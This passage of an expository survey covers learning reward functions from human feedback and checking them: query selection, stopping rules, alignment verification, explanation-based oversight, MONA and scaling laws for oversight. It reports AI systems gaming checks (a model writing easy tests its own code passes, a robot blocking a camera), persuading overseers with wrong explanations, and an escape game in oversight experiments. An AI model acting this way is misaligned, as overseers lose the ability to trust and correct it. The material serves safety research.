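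Twelve people then tried the coffee task in four conditions, with and without the adjusted beliefs and with and without the instruction to focus. Each person answered ten questions for each of two neglected features in every condition, or 80 questions in total. The adjusted beliefs and the instruction each significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest.

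The late decline did not outweigh the benefit within these ten questions. A narrower task may help real people more than it helps simulated people, who can weigh every feature at once. However, the researchers told the robot which feature the teaching had neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify that feature itself. They also told participants what the robot's goals were.

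The instruction made questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and significantly reduced the workload people reported. But people didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not significantly prefer having the instruction. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and the same missing information made the simulated robots perform worse.

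Merker and colleagues also compared these workload ratings with those of the 12 people who had guided a robot arm by hand in the earlier study. Physical demand was much lower for choices (3.8) than for demonstrations (31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 compared with 24.2), but not significantly so. Choosing therefore took less physical effort, but there is no clear evidence that it took less mental effort.

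### Choosing the test situations

The choice of test states hardly matters for a linear reward, but for a neural network it can determine whether the overseer sees an error. In the earlier speed example, a question at 55 km/h would show whether the reward function penalizes speeding, but one at 45 km/h would be useless.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses information gain to find such situations for engineers who write reward functions by hand. An engineer usually writes a reward function that works in a few situations, then revises it after discovering a failure elsewhere. The paper's method treats each version as evidence about what the engineer wants and looks for a new situation in which the next revision should reveal the most about the intended reward.

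They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. For comparison, a second program chose the situations that looked most difficult because other cars and traffic cones were close. These were often repetitive or already solved by earlier revisions. Choosing situations by information gain revealed less obvious problems, including a crash on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles.

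In a study with 14 robotics experts, choosing situations by information gain led to reward functions with fewer driving-rule violations than choosing them for difficulty or at random. Some situations that the experts rated as the clearest failures involved no violations of the seven rules the researchers had defined. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which a rule against collisions would not catch.

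A similar search could help REVEALE find a test state for a nonlinear reward, but it would take a lot of computation. He and Dragan's program must plan a route for every plausible reward function in every situation it considers. With 1,000 reward functions and 100 situations, it must make 100,000 plans before each question. The search also needs a simulator that can produce the important situations, such as a lone dog, because the program can only propose situations that the simulator generates.

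### Questions that show what the learner knows

The most informative question for the learner can mislead the overseer about what the learner has already learned. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey describe a robot that has learned that it should stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question may be a choice between a low path that stacks the dishes and a high path that doesn't. A person who sees this choice will probably think the robot is still unsure about stacking.

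If the robot chose questions only to show what it knows, it could display two paths that both stack the dishes but rise and fall at different times. The person would understand that the robot is unsure only about height. But if both paths have the same average height, the robot learns nothing from the answer. A better question compares a path that stays low with one that starts high and comes down, where both end by stacking the dishes.

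Habibian and colleagues have the robot look for such compromises by maximizing

gain(Q) + λ · b(Q).

Here b(Q) is how strongly a person who sees question Q would believe in the robot's actual state of knowledge, and λ sets how much this matters. To estimate b(Q), the robot assumes that people take whatever varies between the options as a sign of what it doesn't know. If the person's answers are consistent, the robot provably shifts over time from gathering information to showing what it has learned, because it has less and less left to learn.

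Ten people taught a real robot with this combined method and with one that used information gain alone. They rated the learned behaviour about equally, but found the combined method's questions easier and more revealing. In a second study, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Ten new participants noticed this when the robot used the combined method, but with information gain alone they were unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned.

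The same ten people also taught a robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. The robot usually needed between two and four answers. People stopped after about six questions with the combined method, but answered all twelve when the robot used information gain alone. A learner can therefore need far fewer answers than it takes to convince a person that it is ready. REVEALE partly avoids this problem because it shows its best current explanation at the start of every round.

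### When to stop

A learner could also decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost, c(Q), which can reflect the time it takes or how hard it is to understand. The robot picks the question with the highest gain(Q) − c(Q) and stops when that highest value is negative.

Suppose R3 and R4 are the only candidates left, both are equally likely, and the overseer answers a question about plastic bags with a 10% error rate. The first answer is expected to give 0.53 bits of information. If the answers keep agreeing, the second is expected to give 0.21 bits, the third 0.03 and the fourth 0.003. If the learner asks only when it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits, it would stop after two matching answers, when it is 98.8% sure.

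Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, but their proof compares stopping only with asking a fixed number of further questions. A learner that can stop at any time sometimes does better by continuing. Suppose it is 95% sure and the penalty for each question is 0.12 bits. The next answer is expected to provide 0.115 bits of information, so under the rule the learner stops. But there is a 14% chance of a surprising answer, after which another question would be expected to provide 0.47 bits. If the learner asks one more question, and a second only after a surprise, it gains 0.18 bits on average for an average penalty of 0.14 bits.

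Bits also say nothing about consequences. It may take one bit to learn whether a car should stop for dogs and one bit to learn which of two harmless routes it should prefer. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore have a robot stop when it expects its behaviour to be good enough. They measure how far a policy falls short as

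regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random),

where each V is the expected total reward of a policy: the best one, the robot's own and one that acts at random. A regret of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than random.

The robot can't calculate its true regret because it doesn't know the intended reward. Instead, it draws many reward functions from its posterior and calculates its regret under each. If its regret is below 5% under 970 out of 1,000, it can stop with 95% confidence, even after allowing for sampling error. In a small grid world, the estimated upper limit on regret came close to zero after five or six demonstrations, and it was almost always at least as high as the true regret.

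This rule ignores ambiguity that doesn't affect behaviour, so it can save many questions. But it relies on the posterior being accurate. If a person mistakenly approved R1 under REVEALE's strict rule, the calculated regret would be zero, and the learner would stop asking questions. The calculation also covers only the surroundings the learner plans for, so a car that uses R1 has no regret in a town where dogs never walk alone.

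### Checking a learner without teaching it

An overseer who only wants to know whether a learner is acceptable can sometimes find out with very few questions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare this check to a driving test. The tester already has a reward function, and the learner answers the questions. The learner passes if and only if every policy that is optimal under its own reward function is also optimal under the tester's.

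Their first theorem states that an efficient exact test exists if two conditions hold. The learner must be rational, meaning it always picks the best action under its own reward function. Its reward must be a weighted sum of features that the learner and tester share. The theorem covers four types of question.

| What the tester asks the learner for | Questions needed with k features | Example with 5 features |
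|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in selected situations | At most k | 5 |
| The total future reward it expects | At most k(d + 1) | 25 if d = 4 |
| Its preferences between trajectories | Depends on the pairs | 2 in one small grid world with 3 features |

Here d is the largest number of situations that can follow a single action. With answers about rewards or future rewards, the tester solves a set of equations to recover the learner's weights, w′. The tester then checks that

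w′ · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

for every situation s, every best action a and every worse action b. Φ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the tester expects in total if the learner takes action a and then follows the tester's best policy. In other words, the learner's weights must always favour what the tester considers the better action.

The car is a simple example if each decision affects only the present moment. The tester wants R3. Stopping earns nothing, while driving on earns a small credit for progress, w_prog, and incurs any penalties that apply.

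| Situation | Right action | Condition on the learner's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian alone | Stop | w_ped + w_prog < 0 |
| Dog alone | Stop | w_dog + w_prog < 0 |
| Pedestrian with dog | Stop | w_ped + w_dog + w_both + w_prog < 0 |
| Plastic bag | Drive on | w_bag + w_prog > 0 |
| Empty road | Drive on | w_prog > 0 |

With the DogWalk weights and a progress credit of 0.1, R1 fails because its total for driving past a lone dog is +0.1. R2 fails for lone pedestrians as well as lone dogs, and R4 fails for plastic bags. R3 passes. A reward function with weights of −5 for a pedestrian, −3 for a dog, +4 for both together and 0 for a bag also passes, because it leads to the same decisions as R3. The tester doesn't need to find out which of these two the learner has.

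This is one reason checking can take fewer questions than learning. Another is that a learner has to search, while a tester already knows the answer. Finding a secret number between 1 and 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no questions, but confirming a correct guess takes only one.

Brown and colleagues prove a stronger version of this result for a tester who can build any test environment and see everything the learner would do in it. Such a tester needs only two environments, however precise the check has to be. The number of environments needed to learn a reward function in a similar way grows with the logarithm of the required precision and of the number of situations. But each environment is a very large question, since the answer is a complete policy.

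The number of preference comparisons needed is less certain. Brown and colleagues say that a logarithmic number of random comparisons is enough, but they rely on the same halving argument as Proposition 3, and that argument overstates what random choices achieve. Carefully chosen comparisons avoid this problem. In a grid world with a goal, ordinary ground and water, one of two comparisons checked that the learner would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other checked that it preferred ground to water.

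The tests take an overseer little time once the tester has a reward function, because a program can compare the answers. But few overseers can write one down, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences. In a driving simulation, they collected up to 100 preferences from a simulated person and turned them into a short list of comparisons for the learner. One test with perfect accuracy used six comparisons. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, the test was 72% accurate.

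At 30 seconds each, 100 preferences would take a person 50 minutes. This saves no time with a single learner, but the same test can check many learners, or every new version of one. Mahmud and colleagues point out that the test, unlike REVEALE, can't repair a learner.

### What a passed test leaves unproved

A passed test shows only that the learner agrees with the tester's reward function. If that function comes from a person's preferences and is wrong about dogs, a learner with the same error will pass. The features may also be incomplete. If neither the tester nor the learner has a feature for cyclists, the two could agree perfectly and the learner could still endanger cyclists.

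Assuming that the learner is rational rules out another failure, in which the learner reports R3's weights but acts on R1's because its explanation is unfaithful or its planning is poor. The tester could watch the learner's actions instead, but Brown and colleagues show that an exact test is impossible if the tester can ask only what the learner would do. A learner that sometimes acts at random might give the right answer during the test and do something else later.

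The guarantee also holds only in certain environments. The conditions in the first theorem come from one environment, so if Brown and colleagues' tester derives a test from a town without lone dogs, the test does not include the condition for them. Their two-environment test covers infinitely many environments, but these must all contain the same situations and differ only in matters such as which actions are possible.

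More general work finds similar limits. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats behavioural tests as filters that can reveal problems within the tested range but give no information about behaviour outside it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a proof that finite observations cannot generally certify a system for an unlimited range of inputs, though it accepts that narrower properties may be checkable.

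Random sampling gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. If a car behaves correctly in 100 situations drawn at random from its normal traffic, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3% of such situations. But if lone dogs appear in one situation out of 10,000, the sample has only a 1% chance of including any. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses the same kind of reasoning to work out what a sample of requirements can guarantee about the rest. The guarantee covers only the population from which the sample is drawn, and whether that population captures what people want is a separate problem.

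## Does the method scale to language models and stronger learners?

The largest learner in REVEALE's experiments was a four-layer neural network, and its features had everyday names such as coins and enemies. Language models have billions of parameters and no such list of features, and some already do work that their overseers couldn't do themselves. A stronger learner may have a better model of what people want, so it should need to ask fewer questions. But its objective is harder to explain, and it may be better at persuading people.

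### Why a few approvals might be enough

Paul Christiano argues on Arbital that a few approvals may be enough for a learner that takes whatever action it expects the overseer to approve. For example, someone who had to win the approval of aliens could watch how the aliens behave, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what they value, and then help them get it.

A learner could do the same with people. It would need approvals only to confirm two hypotheses: that the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes, and that the overseer's own actions lead to desired outcomes. It could infer what those outcomes are from ordinary human behaviour in many contexts. Christiano adds that a good predictor might not need any approvals to form these hypotheses, since the first is a special case of the second.

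This knowledge of people gives the learner a better prior. With R1 to R4 equally likely, the self-driving car starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A learner that has read a great deal about people and their pets might give R3 a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, which leaves only 0.24 bits. Christiano also expects such a learner to treat its inferred reward function as an approximation and to depart from it when people would object to the result. A car that had inferred R1 might therefore still stop for a lone dog.

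To save more of the overseer's time, Christiano has proposed sending only a small random share of decisions for review. The overseer scores each of these between −1 and 1, and training teaches the learner to choose every action as if the overseer were going to score it. If a car makes 36,000 decisions an hour and the overseer reviews one in 1,000, at 30 seconds each, the 36 reviews take 18 minutes. However, random review seldom reaches rare situations. If a lone dog appears in one decision out of 10,000, the overseer will review a decision involving one about once in 280 hours of driving.

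The argument assumes that human behaviour reveals which outcomes people desire. The driving data show how this can fail, although a learner with much broader data would have a better chance. The argument also assumes Christiano's hypothesis that the overseer's approvals depend on real outcomes. A rival hypothesis is that the overseer approves of whatever looks likely to turn out well. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when appearances mislead the overseer, and then the evidence favours the rival. If approval of a harmful action that looks good has a probability of 0.1 under Christiano's hypothesis and 0.9 under the rival, one such approval multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 9, and two multiply them by 81.

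### When the explanation lacks a concept

An explanation can describe an objective only in terms of the features the learner has. Suppose the overseer cares about cyclists, but the learner has no feature for them. The overseer might approve a list of scores that omits cyclists but whose entries are all correct. If they notice the gap and reject the list, the learner will draw another reward function from its posterior, but it won't include cyclists either.

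Stammer and colleagues show how much harm this can do. They trained an image classifier with feedback from a critic, a second network that classifies each image using only the first classifier's explanation. The explanations were maps of the pixels that mattered most. One test used the handwritten digits with misleading grey patches from Ross and colleagues' experiment. In another, each digit's colour indicated the correct label during training but not during testing. The table shows accuracy on the test images.

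| Misleading clue | Training images | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | All misleading | 64% | 79% |
| Patch | Some without the clue | 87% | 88% |
| Colour | All misleading | 59% | 58% |
| Colour | Some without the clue | 87% | 46% |

A pixel map can show that the classifier relies on the corner instead of the digit. But it can't show whether a pixel matters for its colour or its position, so the feedback couldn't correct a reliance on colour. The last row exaggerates the harm, because the network without the critic trained directly on the images that lacked the clue, while the network with the critic learned from them only through the critic's feedback. Stammer and colleagues expect explanations based on concepts to solve the problem, but leave this to future work.

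For language models, one way to supply such concepts is to build them into the reward model. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, used ten: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Their model first scores an answer y to a question x on each concept, and then combines the scores:

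r(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y).

Here c₁ is the score on the first concept and w₁ is how much that concept matters for this question. For each question, the reward is a weighted sum, like the linear rewards in REVEALE. An overseer could therefore read the ten weights and approve or reject them, although Laguna and colleagues did not test this.

The model learns what the concepts mean from labels, each recording which of two answers is better on one concept, such as honesty. Labelling 1,000 pairs of answers on all ten concepts would take 10,000 judgements, or 83 hours at 30 seconds each. Laguna and colleagues therefore had the model select the labels with the highest expected information gain. Its concept scores became accurate faster than with randomly chosen labels, but it predicted overall preferences about equally well either way. Selecting labels for the concepts with the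 most uncertain scores brought no clear benefit.

This is encouraging for explanations, because the concept scores improved without reducing accuracy. But the labels came from GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human labels. The list of concepts is also fixed and doesn't include flattery. A model that had learned to favour flattering answers might score them as more helpful, and an overseer would see only a sensible weight on helpfulness. Free-text explanations, like RewardExplainer's, can include any concept, but more than half of its reasons failed their editing tests.

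### When the explanation holds only nearby

The weights in Laguna and colleagues' model change from one question to the next, so approving them for a medical question says little about a legal one. Gradient explanations of neural networks have the same limitation. A gradient g at test state s gives the approximation

R(s′) ≈ R(s) + g · (φ(s′) − φ(s)),

where φ(s) is the list of features in situation s. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error at distance d is at most ½Ld². Going ten times as far from the test state can therefore make the error a hundred times as large. Checking more states helps, but even twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations.

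A learner can instead explain a bad answer by pointing to the training data behind it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) start with language model answers that a reviewer would find unsatisfactory. The model presumably gave such an answer because its reward model scored it highly, so they look for the human preferences that produced the high score.

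The method represents each answer as a list of numbers taken from the last layer of the reward model. It represents each training comparison as the difference between the preferred answer and the other one. A program ranks the comparisons by how close they are to the bad answer, and adds them one by one until a weighted average of the chosen comparisons reproduces it. (If no average can match the answer exactly, the program uses the nearest point that one can reach.) The same weights then account for the reward. For example, if three comparisons have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the preferred answers won by 4, 2 and 1 points, the reward is

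0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.8.

Liu and colleagues then train the reward model in reverse on these comparisons, so that it assigns the recorded preferences a lower probability. They use the new rewards to retrain the language model on the questions it answered badly, while keeping its behaviour on the others close to what it was. A correction can therefore spread to any question that the same comparisons had influenced.

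Liu and colleagues tested the method on conversation and summarizing, with models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They used 500 questions to find bad answers, which a reward model marked using a threshold that people had chosen. On new questions, GPT-4 chose the corrected models' answers over the starting model's 73–80% of the time, compared with 67–71% before the correction. The paper also reports win rates according to a reward model, but GPT-4's choices are the fairer measure because the same reward model had marked the bad answers. Some of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than from finding the right comparisons.

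Tracing works best when the training data contain a mistake. Liu and colleagues note that bad answers can also result from missing information, which their method doesn't address. If a car that has learned R1 hits a lone dog, the nearest recordings might show drivers correctly stopping for a pedestrian with dogs, and unlearning those would make the car drive worse. The search could also become slow with large datasets, since the paper's worst-case bound on the work grows about 23-fold when the number of comparisons doubles.

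### When persuasion earns approval

Training a language model on approvals of its own explanations rewards it for making them more persuasive. REVEALE avoids this problem by using a fixed formula. To see how strong this incentive could be, suppose again that 20% of the explanations are right, and that the overseer approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones.

| Change in the learner | Explanations that are right | Wrong explanations approved | Total approved |
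|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Twice as many right explanations | 40% | 30% | 54% |
| More persuasive wording | 20% | 60% | 66% |

In this example, the learner gains twice as much from better wording as from doubling its accuracy. The share of its approvals that are deserved would then fall from 43% to 27%.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes part of this incentive. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, including any later approval it helps to win. Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), before seeing an action's consequences, the overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be. The method then trains the learner to maximize only the reward and approval for its current step.

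For example, a learner might choose between a plain explanation and one that makes the overseer less critical in the next round. The plain one earns an approval score of 0.6 in both rounds, and the other earns 0.5 now and 1.0 in the next round. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the scores from both rounds, so it trains the learner to give the second explanation (1.5 against 1.2). MONA trains it to give the plain one, because only the current round's score counts (0.6 against 0.5).

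In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write easy tests that its code could pass without solving the task. In another experiment, a simulated robot had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched, and it learned to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more boxes. MONA prevented both strategies, even though the overseer could not detect them.

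Under MONA, a learner can still be rewarded for a single explanation that is persuasive but wrong, as in the table. MONA also limits what a strong learner can achieve, because an action that the overseer doesn't recognise as useful earns no approval, even if it would have worked.

### When the overseer can't follow the explanation

An accurate explanation may still be too technical for the overseer. For example, a learner that designs proteins might correctly explain that it penalizes exposed water-repellent surfaces, but many people who want an effective medicine could not say whether this penalty serves their purpose.

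Christiano proposes letting the overseer consult other AI systems, so that a person and an AI judge the learner together. This is enough if the team can evaluate what the learner does. He contrasts this with having a program model human decisions as partly rational and partly mistaken, then pursue the rational part with better methods than people have. He considers the second approach unproven.

Stammer and colleagues' critic replaces the person. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points across four image datasets, and by 2.1 and 2.6 points with smaller training sets. The explanations also became more faithful to what the classifier relies on. Removing the parts of an image they marked as important reduced the classifier's performance more than before.

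The benefit depended on having enough data and a competent critic. With only 30 images of birds, accuracy fell from 66% to 64%. With 3,000 handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.3% with a normal critic but fell to 93.1% when the critic guessed.

The critic also didn't require explanations that a person could follow. After training, a simple program could identify a digit from its explanation alone 99.9% of the time, up from 12%, but a private code between the two networks could also produce this accuracy.

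### Can AI judge in the overseer's place?

The critic relied on a task with known answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests AI judgement without known answers by asking language models which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. This resembles REVEALE's choice between two explanations, because the correct answer is whatever the expert prefers.

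Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

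The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the weakest did so about 41% of the time. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the preferences 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

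More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. But the models made systematic errors. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although their instructions included the researchers' scoring guidance not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

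Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs, which is much worse than guessing. The same-question pairs are the most similar to REVEALE's pairs, in which both explanations concern the same test state.

Some models improved when they saw examples of researchers' preferences, but others did not. The models often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. An AI that learned an overseer's taste from past approvals could rely on similar shortcuts, which would bring back the original problem that several rules fit the data.

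The human figure of 77% also needs qualification. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, and discussion helped only when they were strongly confident. In replies to readers, the *TASTE* team accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. One reader objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models couldn't search the web.

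Greater general ability doesn't seem to be enough. Baig and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The *TASTE* team expects models to get much better at judging research with measurable results, because tests of that skill are easier to build. The team is unsure how far the skill will carry over to questions that only human judgement can settle.

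A judge that is right 60% of the time still provides 0.03 bits of information per choice, by the formula for yes-or-no answers, compared with 0.22 bits for a judge that is right 77% of the time. Picking one reward function out of a thousand would take at least 340 answers from the first judge and 45 from the second. An AI can easily give 340 answers, but the calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge consistently prefers the wrong kind of explanation, more answers will make the learner more certain of the wrong objective.

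An AI judge also gives the learner something new to exploit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it is the behaviour to expect from a learner trained on an AI's approval.

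### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how quickly oversight fails as the learner becomes stronger than the overseer. They treat oversight as a game in which a stronger AI tries to defeat a weaker one that is overseeing it. Both sides have Elo ratings, like chess players. If the overseer's rating is O and the stronger system's is S, the overseer wins with probability

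1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

These ratings measure skill at a particular oversight game, which depends on general ability. Below a certain level of general ability, a model is too weak to play the game, and above a higher level, extra ability no longer helps. Between those levels, its rating rises linearly with general ability. The slope can differ between the two roles, so a 400-point gap in general ability may produce a larger or smaller gap in game ratings.

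Engels and colleagues also study chains of oversight, a version of the teamwork Christiano proposed. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Shorter steps make each check easier, but they require more checks, each of which can fail. Suppose the general gap is 400 points, each point of general ability adds one point in the game, and the overseer has a 300-point advantage because checking is easier than deceiving.

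| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |

Two steps work best in this example, but the chain still fails more often than it succeeds. The results from real models were mostly worse. For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

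These estimates are for a stronger system that is trying to defeat the overseer, so they have little relevance to a learner that calculates its explanations with a fixed formula, but more to a language model that has learned to win approval. Oversight succeeded far more often in debate, the game most similar to a choice between two explanations, than in the other games, but it still failed almost half the time.
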